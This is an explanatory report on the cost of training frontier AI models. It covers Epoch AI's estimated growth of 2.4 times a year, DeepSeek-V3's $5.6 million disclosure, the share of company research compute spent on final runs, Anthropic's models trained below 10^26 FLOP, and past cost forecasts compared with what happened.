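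Epoch AI still uses the rental method when the evidence suits it. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, Epoch AI had better information about the cluster and the length of the run than about the training compute. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low figures gives 86 million chip-hours and multiplying the high ones gives 396 million, so the estimates differ by a factor of more than four even before a rental price is applied.

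### Growth of 2.4 times a year

The current version of the paper fits a trend line to the costs of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. For owned hardware and energy, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs would rise about 1,100-fold over eight years, compared with about 250-fold at the low end of the interval and 5,000-fold at the high end. At rental prices, costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year.

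Some sources still cite figures from the paper's first version, which differ too little from the current ones to matter. That version covered 45 models and put the growth in rental costs at 2.6 times a year. It gave the same 2.4 times a year for owned hardware, but with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, which still appears in the current version's conclusion.

The two growth rates, 2.4 and 2.5, only partly confirm each other, because both methods multiply the same estimates of chip-hours by a price. If those estimates were consistently too low for recent models, both growth rates would be too low as well. The comparison does show that cloud rents and depreciated hardware prices changed at similar rates.

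The growth rate also changed little when the researchers selected the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead. But excluding models that ran on Google's TPUs raised it to nearly 3 times a year, so the lower overall rate depends partly on the estimated cost of those chips. For developers that buy from NVIDIA, costs probably rose faster than the overall rate.

### Staff and experiments

In the owned-hardware estimate, chips account for about 45% of the cost of a final training run on average, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. These shares are approximate because the researchers applied the same networking share to every cluster and based the server share on three price comparisons.

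To estimate the cost of developing a model, the researchers added the developer's other computing, such as experiments, fine-tuning and evaluation. They assumed that total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a middle value of 2.2. The evidence for this multiplier is thin, but it all suggests that developers use more compute than the final run alone. The smaller versions of GPT-3 used about 14% as much compute as the main model. OPT-175B's developers thought their total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run, and the BLOOM project used about 63% of its compute on smaller models.

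The multiplier raises GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million and GPT-3's to about $4 million. These figures exclude staff costs, which the researchers estimated for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors that each developer listed, estimated how much of their working time the project took, and added up their pay from the first experiments to publication.

| Share of development cost | With staff equity | Without staff equity |
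|---|---|---|
| Research and development staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Hardware | 47–65% | 60–74% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Equity, the shares employees receive as part of their pay, makes a large difference to these estimates, although its value depends on what investors think the company is worth.

If hardware was between 47% and 65% of GPT-4's development cost, the total was roughly $140 million to $190 million, or about four times the $40 million cost of the final training run.

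Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, and the researchers think this is unusual for a frontier model. Google's cheap TPUs keep the hardware cost down, which makes every other cost a larger share of the total. Google also listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4 and 25 for GPT-3. The researchers assumed that the 428 people listed only as "Contributors" each spent about 1% of their time on the project, but they suspect that their staff estimate is still too high.

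Staff made up a substantial share of the cost, and that share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though hardware spending rose more than twentyfold. Staff costs would therefore have risen about as fast as computing costs. The researchers warn against assuming that the share will stay the same, because they had only four models to compare, one of them an outlier.

### Why the 2023 report found slower growth at the top

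The 2023 report estimated growth for large-scale systems at only 1.6 times a year, mainly because its selection rule left out many cheaper models from the early years. The top-ten rule compares each model only with those that came before it, so a model could qualify in 2016 with far less compute than it would have needed in 2022.

An estimated cost for TPUs also let the researchers include Google's models while still pricing the hardware each developer actually used. The 2023 report included such estimates for only six large-scale systems. Epoch AI's later estimates differ from its 2023 estimates for the same models.

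| Model | Year | 2023 report, trend line | 2023 report, actual chip | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 2016 | – | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | $1.5 million | – | $0.6 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $0.7 million | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | $2.1 million | $3.0 million | $4 million |
| PaLM | 2022 | $3.2 million | – | $3 million |

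The 2023 report used 2020 dollars and the later estimates use 2023 dollars, which raises them by a little under a fifth. After adjusting for this, the estimates fell for the two early systems and rose for two of the three later ones, which makes the trend steeper. Between GNMT and Megatron-Turing NLG, the actual-chip estimates grew by 1.6 times a year and the later estimates by 1.8. The new prices alone therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 1.6 and 2.4.

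The lower figure for AlphaGo Zero may be less accurate than the earlier one, since Cottier thought in 2023 that the true cost was probably at least $17.5 million. If so, this early point in the new series is too low by a factor of about 30, and correcting it would flatten the trend somewhat.

GPT-3's higher cost in the 2024 study comes mostly from lower utilisation. The 2024 method counts the servers and the network, which more than doubles the price of the hardware, but it also assumes the hardware had lost value before the run and writes it off more slowly. These changes almost cancel out, so an hour on one V100 costs about $0.50 under either method. At that rate, the 2024 total of $2 million implies nearly 4 million chip-hours, while the 2023 estimate assumed about 2.1 million. The later estimate therefore implies utilisation closer to 20% than the 35% that the 2023 report set for every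 system, though this is a rough calculation because the $2 million is rounded.

### Updates to the trend since 2024

Cottier and Rahman (2024) extended the series in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, but the title does not quite match the reported rate. Growth of 2.4 times a year means a doubling every nine and a half months. Doubling every eight months would mean growth of 2.8 times a year, which is closer to the study's result without TPUs. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave the 2.4-times growth rate and the eight-month doubling time side by side.

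The series now runs from GNMT to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. These are some of the estimates in Epoch AI's table, with the cost per unit of compute worked out from them:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | Cost per 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | $6.5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $1.9 million |
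| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $1.3 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $1.0 million |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the cost of a unit of compute fell more than sixfold, but the amount of compute used in a training run rose about 1,600-fold. The cost of a run therefore rose 250-fold, or about 2.9-fold a year. From GNMT in 2016 to Grok 4, it rose 2.4-fold a year, the same rate as the fitted trend.

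Some rows in the full table are unreliable. AlphaGo Zero is listed at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and $600,000, while the image-recognition model Xception is listed at two-thirds as much compute and only $10,000. AlphaGo Zero's compute and cost figures probably don't describe the same work. The cost of FLAN 137B, a Google language model, looks too low, at less than a tenth of PaLM's for almost as much compute. Cost per FLOP is reliable only for models whose two figures clearly refer to the same training run.

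The bigger weakness is that only one of the 59 models in the table, Grok 4, dates from after August 2024. Epoch AI still listed it in 2026 as the largest known training run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, found that in July 2026 the highest cost in Epoch AI's data was still roughly ten times that of GPT-4, so the record had apparently not changed for a year. The data don't show whether spending on the largest runs paused or developers trained more expensive models without revealing enough for anyone to estimate the cost.

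Epoch AI's more recent estimates of cost growth are higher. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the cost of buying the hardware for the largest training run has historically grown by a factor of about 3 a year, compared with 2.5 in the 2024 study. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at a factor of 3.5 a year.

Part of the rise from 2.4 to 3.5 times a year probably comes from a change in which models are counted. The older rate covers every kind of model since 2016, including systems for games and image recognition. The newer one is published alongside an estimate that compute grows fivefold a year, which covers language models since 2020. Epoch AI has also narrowed its definition of a frontier model from the top ten at release to the top five, but the 2024 study found that this choice made little difference. The best-documented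 rate for the past decade as a whole is still 2.4 times a year, though a rate of around 3 or 3.5 fits leading language models since 2020 better.

Longer training runs have also pushed up amortised costs. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. A longer run uses up more of the hardware's value, so the amortised cost can rise even if the cluster stays the same. GPT-4's 95-day run used up about 8% of its cluster's initial value, and a nine-month run would use up more than 20%. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, so this source of growth should eventually end.

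### Costs the study leaves out

Even the estimates of full development cost leave out the cost of acquiring training data, such as payments to publishers or to people who write and grade examples. They include the servers and the network but not the building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, or the wages of the people who maintain it. Rental prices cover the data centre, which is one reason they are higher.

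The hardware estimates also exclude the cost of financing. GPT-4's cluster was worth about $440 million when training began. At an assumed interest rate of 8% a year, financing that amount for 95 days would cost about $9 million, or almost a quarter of the hardware cost of the run.

All these omissions make the dollar estimates too low, and they could affect the growth rate too. If developers now spend a larger share of their budgets on data than they did in 2016, for example, the true cost of building a frontier model has grown faster than the cost of its hardware and energy.

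## What companies' accounts and disclosures show about training costs

Companies' own figures broadly support outside estimates of what a final training run costs, and show that the run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. At the three companies where Epoch AI could compare the two, final runs accounted for about a tenth to a quarter of spending on research computing. Most of the detailed figures come from developers of open-weight models or from companies that had to publish accounts before selling shares, and the most expensive runs at the leading laboratories are still the least documented.

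### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

The best-known disclosure came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it estimated that training its new language model cost $5.576 million. It calculated this figure by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.

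| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is therefore what the final training run would have cost at an assumed rental price, which may differ from what DeepSeek paid. Pretraining ran on 2,048 chips for a little under two months. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would have cost about $51 million to buy, not including servers and networking.

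DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and smaller experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, because it counts only chip-hours. The $10,000 for post-training looks especially low because DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a DeepSeek R1-series model, and the total excludes the cost of training that model.

The reported chip-hours are plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many sub-networks at a time. Six operations × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to sustain about 35% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or a smaller share of its top speed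 in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek also used, and neither rate would be unusual.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately checked the reported chip-hours using standard formulas that relate a model's size to its training data and compute. The formulas predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The predicted cost was only $2.9 million because the calculation assumed that each chip rented for less than $1.20 an hour.

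### Was DeepSeek-V3 unusually cheap?

The $5.6 million is more fairly compared with the cost of another final run than with the whole budgets of American laboratories. Many people made the second comparison and concluded that DeepSeek had matched those laboratories for almost nothing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, and rates its performance as comparable to DeepSeek-V3's or worse. At $2 an hour, that run would have cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as DeepSeek's.

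Nearly all of this gap comes from the models' designs. Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. Training DeepSeek-V3 therefore took fewer operations, so there is no need to assume that the company had unusually cheap chips or hid some of its training hours.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained 9 to 12 months earlier, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 somewhat weaker than the leading American models, and thought that difference would halve the cost again. A model of DeepSeek-V3's quality should therefore have cost about an eighth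 as much as the American models of a year before.

Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits Amodei's "a few tens of millions" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the two models were equally good, as DeepSeek's benchmark results suggested, the expected saving would be fourfold, and the implied cost of about $22 million would also roughly fit. But "a few tens of millions" is vague enough to fit a wide range of trends, so the comparison shows only that DeepSeek's cost was compatible with the trend. Amodei also had an interest in the matter, since he headed a competitor and his essay defended export controls.

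His stronger point was that the cost of one training run differs from a company's total spending. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If those reports are right, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster equal to about 4% of its chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

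### Other developers' chip-hours

Several other developers have published the number of chip-hours used to train a model, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects some of these figures. Where the developer gave no dollar figure, the table uses DeepSeek's assumption of $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | What the hours cover | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Training | 2.1 million (H100) | about $4 million |
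| Apertus-70B (Swiss universities) | Training | about 6 million (H200) | about $12 million |
| MiniMax-M1 (MiniMax) | Reinforcement learning only | 0.26 million (H800) | $0.53 million, as stated |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B (AI Singapore) | Adapting a Llama model to South-East Asian languages | 0.08 million (H100 and H200) | about $0.15 million |

The two lowest costs in the table cover only the last stages of building a model. AI Singapore started from a model that Meta had already trained, and MiniMax, a Chinese company, applied reinforcement learning to a model it had already pretrained. An H200 is a better chip than an H800 and would normally rent for more, so the Apertus figure is probably too low.

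Even OpenAI's entry is for a small open-weight model, which uses about 5 billion parameters per token. These disclosures suggest that outsiders can estimate the cost of a training run fairly well when they know the model's design and training data. They don't show whether estimates are accurate for models such as GPT-4 and Grok 4, whose developers have kept those details secret.

### Final runs and research budgets

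MiniMax reported a cost of $0.53 million for M1's reinforcement learning. Its accounts show that it spent about $141 million on computing for research and development in a year, more than 260 times as much.

MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published such figures because they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with estimates for the two companies' final training runs, and added Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

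| Company | Research spending covered | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that other models write), basic research, and models the companies never released.

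To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

They used the H800's top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A developer pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, so they matched each company's spending to the models it released over a period that began and ended one quarter later.

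They then ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Each time, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, because both depend largely on the chips and the market. Errors in these inputs therefore don't average out across a company's models.

The biggest uncertainty is the training cost of Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator. Denain and Wu's middle estimate is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the whole company's share, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Adding back Hailuo 02 gives a share of roughly 16% if it cost $5 million to train, or 48% if it cost $51 million. If Z.ai's estimate is proportionally as uncertain as MiniMax's without Hailuo, Z.ai's share is between about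 6% and 24%.

Some details of the data could also change these shares. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives MiniMax nearly the same research compute, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If that is the right period, the full year's total was higher and the share lower. Z.ai's figure covers only computing that it bought from other companies, so any research on its own machines would also lower its share. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage more expensive and so raise the shares.

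These are shares of spending, and the final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation. Chips spend more time idle during research, while researchers fix errors or wait between experiments, than during a final run, which engineers tune to keep the chips busy.

Still, final runs would need to have cost several times the middle estimate to take up most of the research budget at OpenAI or Z.ai. The main finding is therefore fairly safe, though OpenAI's total is an outside estimate and only the two Chinese totals come from company documents. The comparison is a weak test of Epoch AI's training estimates, because much higher estimates would also fit within the budgets that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed.

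The shares imply that research computing costs about 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, well above the middle value of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Applying OpenAI's 2024 ratio to GPT-4's final run gives about $420 million of research computing, rather than their $90 million. But the two multipliers measure different things, because a company's research budget also covers later models, abandoned projects and other products, so much of it doesn't belong to the cost of any single model.

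Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some of this research. These companies can read what others publish, train on the output of stronger models, or just learn that an approach works, so final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not, because its share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it doesn't settle the question.

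### Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

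Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that he had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about what a cluster of 50,000 H100s could provide. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the cluster to 25,000 H100s and cut his estimate of the parameters used per token from 650 billion to 450 billion. Outsiders can easily make such errors when a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the amount of training data, because they have to work backwards from the model's price and speed.

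Denain and Wu's formula gives an idea of what 10^26 FLOP costs. At 35% utilisation, the top of their range, the run takes about 80 million H800-hours:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 8 × 10^7

At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that comes to about $120 million to $240 million. This is a rough conversion, and neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI has published it as the cost of a Claude model. At 15% utilisation, the range would be $280 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. If half the operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 35%, the cost would be $270 million to $540 million. Newer chips or 8-bit arithmetic could make the run cheaper.

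Since 10^26 FLOP is an upper limit for these models, many of them probably cost less. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is equivalent to $100 million per 10^26 FLOP on hardware the developer owns. Rental estimates are typically about twice as high, so the results of the two methods are roughly consistent.

Nesov pointed out that the limit applies only to "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guessed that the still larger model whose pretraining Anthropic had delayed until January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 15 times the limit.

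Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家 reported that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI, Google or xAI spend on a training run.

The disclosure is consistent with Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.4 times a year, because that rate covers only the most compute-intensive models, and most Claude models of 2026 used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4 did in 2025. But the disclosure also shows that a model can advance the state of the art without being among the most expensive to train. The cost of the most capable models may therefore have grown more slowly than the cost of the largest runs.

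Outsiders overestimated the number of operations used to train Claude. Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates for BLOOM and OPT-175B were too low because they underestimated the price of a chip-hour. An estimate for a secretive company can contain both errors, which may partly cancel out.

### Total spending on computing

Anthropic's total spending on computing is much larger than the cost of any such run. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

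Some of Anthropic's increase came from higher prices. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic attributes $5 billion of the quarter's costs to computing under short-term contracts, which it describes as significantly more expensive than comparable computing under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About half of the quarter's compute spending was therefore at premium prices, and the amount of computing Anthropic could use probably grew more slowly than its bill. Chips rented at short notice for a training run could also cost more than the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour in Denain and Wu's formula.

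Anthropic is replacing the short-term contracts with longer ones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. That sum covers many years, so it isn't directly comparable with a single year's spending.

Only part of this money pays for research. The rest pays for serving customers. Epoch AI has separated the two for three companies in 2025:

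| Company | Period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their share prospectuses. Anthropic's are less certain because they rest on press reports of its projections near the end of the year. Epoch AI worked out the serving cost from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so the direct costs of providing the service took the other 60%. It assumed these costs were all for computing.

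Anthropic's split of compute spending between research and serving customers has probably changed since then. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and it must have needed far more computing to serve its customers. If research still took 60% of compute spending, it cost about $6 billion that quarter, and a $240 million training run would have been 4% of that. If research's share had fallen to 25%, the same run would have been about 10% of research spending.

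Anthropic has published some figures on how it divides its research compute. In one week of July 2026, about 6% went to safety work and about 12% to research and development that AI carried out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both are shares of research compute alone, so they don't show how Anthropic splits its total compute between research and running models for users, and a single week may not be typical.

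### How research budgets grow faster than training runs

Experiments can use more compute than the final training run. Suppose a laboratory plans a final run of 10^26 FLOP and first tests 200 ideas, each with 1% of that compute. The tests take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice as much as the run. If one of the ideas halves the compute needed to reach a given ability, the laboratory can match its planned model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or use the planned compute and get the benefit of a run twice as large. Every later model can use the same improvement. A final run may therefore be modest because the laboratory spent heavily on research.

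Experiments also reduce the risk of wasting a large run. A researcher at Anthropic told Air Street Press, in *Turning compute into intelligence*, that promising results go to the people who plan the big training runs, who try to reduce uncertainty before committing the compute. A mistake in the final run could waste months of computing on tens of thousands of chips, far more than a mistake in a small test would.

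Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent gains in ability. According to 机器之心, he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, but he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it.

His own data show how much a model can improve after pretraining. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of abilities rose from 130 to 140.5. At OpenAI, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. Anthropic's 10^26 limit includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not the work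 of finding out which tasks and rewards produce a better model. Anthropic maintains thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning.

Counts of released models also leave out some large models. Anthropic's data include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by early December, though it was already using the strongest of them for its own work. Outside estimates like Denain and Wu's count the training of such a model as other research until the developer releases it.

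AI itself may now be increasing demand for research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers can't tell which ideas work without the compute to test them, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute. In his illustrative model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples the work the research staff can do and compute stays the same, progress becomes only about 2.1 times as fast, compared with four times as fast if compute also quadruples. The exponents are assumptions, but the incentive exists in any model where labour and compute each make the other more useful.

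AI agents also use computing power when they write code and run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. This computing power supports research but is used to run finished models, not to train new ones.

Total compute spending at the leading companies may not keep growing this fast. Their computing capacity has grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how fast manufacturers can produce chips.

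## Forecasts of training cost checked against what happened

Since 2020, several forecasters have predicted how expensive a single training run would become, and some of the dates they forecast for have passed. By Epoch AI's estimates, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 was a little over twice the cost of that year's most expensive known run, and Ben Cottier's 2023 forecast was slightly below it. Dario Amodei's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were about 20 times too high. The best-known prediction, a $1 billion run by the start of 2027, is close to coming true and may already have.

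### A ceiling of 1% of GDP

Cotra modeled when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One part of the model was willingness to spend, the most any developer would pay for a single training run in a given year. According to Epoch AI's 2023 report, Cotra expected this to grow quickly to about $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double only about every two years, reaching $100 billion by 2040, because even rich laboratories would find it harder to raise money and justify the expense. The model capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

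The ceiling of 1% of American GDP is a judgement about what a society would tolerate. In 2021, it would have been $233 billion. Cottier, who adopted the ceiling for the 2023 report, noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $257.6 billion that year and was very unlikely to spend most of it on one model. The sum looks less implausible now, because capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

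### CSET's line to the whole American economy

OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) extrapolated the cost of this trend to argue that it had to break. They assumed that compute per dollar would double every four years, so the cost of the largest run would rise about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow from $450 million at the end of 2021 to the GDP of the United States by about 2027.

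The forecast's starting point, a training run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2021, was far too high. No model in Epoch AI's cost table used that much compute before Grok 4 in 2025, and the most expensive 2021 model in the table cost about $4 million. When Cottier asked about this, Lohn and Musser replied that they had meant to show that the growth was unsustainable, and that the starting cost barely affects this conclusion. They were right that it has little effect, because starting at $4 million delays the point when the projected cost reaches GDP by only two years.

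Growth of tenfold a year did stop, but probably before they wrote, so their argument is little evidence of how long growth of two or three times a year can last. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, calculated in 2023 that the hardware cost of one model could in theory exceed American GDP around the mid-2030s (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*).

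### How Epoch AI arrived at 2032 and 2040

The 2023 report asked when a single run would cost $233 billion. The calculation divides the distance to the ceiling by the yearly growth, both in orders of magnitude:

year = starting year + (log₁₀ of ceiling − log₁₀ of starting cost) ÷ growth in OOM a year

The most expensive system in the data was Minerva, at $3.27 million in mid-2022. The logarithm of that cost is 6.51, and the logarithm of $233 billion is 11.37. At the growth rate for all systems, the result is:

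2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2032

Cottier also tried other starting costs and growth rates:

| Version | Starting cost | Growth, OOM a year | Year the cost reaches $233 billion (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems | $3.27 million in 2022 | 0.49 | 2032 (2031 to 2036) |
| Trend for large-scale systems | $3.27 million in 2022 | 0.2 | 2047 (2035 to 2071) |
| Cottier's independent impression | $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 (2032 to 2065) |
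| Cottier's best guess, giving more weight to other forecasters | $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 (2033 to 2062) |

The last two growth rates are based partly on intuition. Blending the two historical trends gave 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, which would reach the ceiling around 2035. Cottier thought the chance of that was more than 10% but not more than 50%, and so cut the blended rate by a quarter to get one growth rate. For the other, Cottier deferred more to Cotra, who expected spending to slow after 2025, and cut the blended rate by half.

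The growth rate affects the forecast date more than the starting cost does. A tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date by two years at the fastest growth rate in the table and by five years at the slowest. Reducing growth from 0.49 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year moves it by 15 years.

### The billion-dollar run

The 2024 study used the same method over a shorter period. Cottier and colleagues started with GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, and applied their growth rate of 2.4 times a year for the 3.8 years to January 2027:

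$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The cost reaches $1 billion in late 2027 if it grows 2.0 times a year, the low end of the researchers' 90% interval, and in spring 2026 if it grows 2.9 times a year, the high end. The researchers thought the date might come sooner because their cost estimates were probably too low. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put GPT-4's training cost at "more than" $100 million. Starting from $100 million, the same growth leads to a $1 billion run in late 2025.

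Amodei expected much faster growth. According to Meyer, he suggested in August 2023 that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. In April 2024 he said that a single run that year would cost close to $1 billion, and that runs could cost up to $10 billion within two years. As head of a company planning such runs, he had information that outsiders lacked.

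Epoch AI projected faster growth at the time. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because compute grew fourfold while hardware became 1.3 times more efficient. The middle line of the projection reached $140 billion by 2030. Sevilla called it a naive extrapolation that left out other considerations.

### How the forecasts compare with Epoch AI's estimates

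The comparisons below use the highest cost in Epoch AI's table by the date of each forecast. The ratios for Cotra and the 2023 report adjust for inflation, because those forecasts were in 2020 dollars and the table is in 2023 dollars.

| Forecast | Predicted cost of the most expensive run | Highest estimate by then | Forecast ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | $500 million (Grok 4) | 2.4 |
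| CSET, 2022 | $450 million at the end of 2021 | $4 million (Megatron-Turing NLG) | about 110 |
| Epoch AI, 2023, trend for all systems | $60 million at the start of 2025 | $50 million (Llama 3.1-405B) | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2023, best guess | $380 million in 2025 | $500 million (Grok 4) | 0.9 |
| Amodei, 2023 | Over $1 billion in 2024 | $50 million (Llama 3.1-405B) | over 20 |
| Amodei, 2023 | Perhaps $10 billion by 2025 | $500 million (Grok 4) | 20 |

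Cotra's forecast is the most impressive, because in 2020 the most expensive training runs cost only a few million dollars. In 2023, Cottier thought the $1 billion figure was roughly ten times too high.

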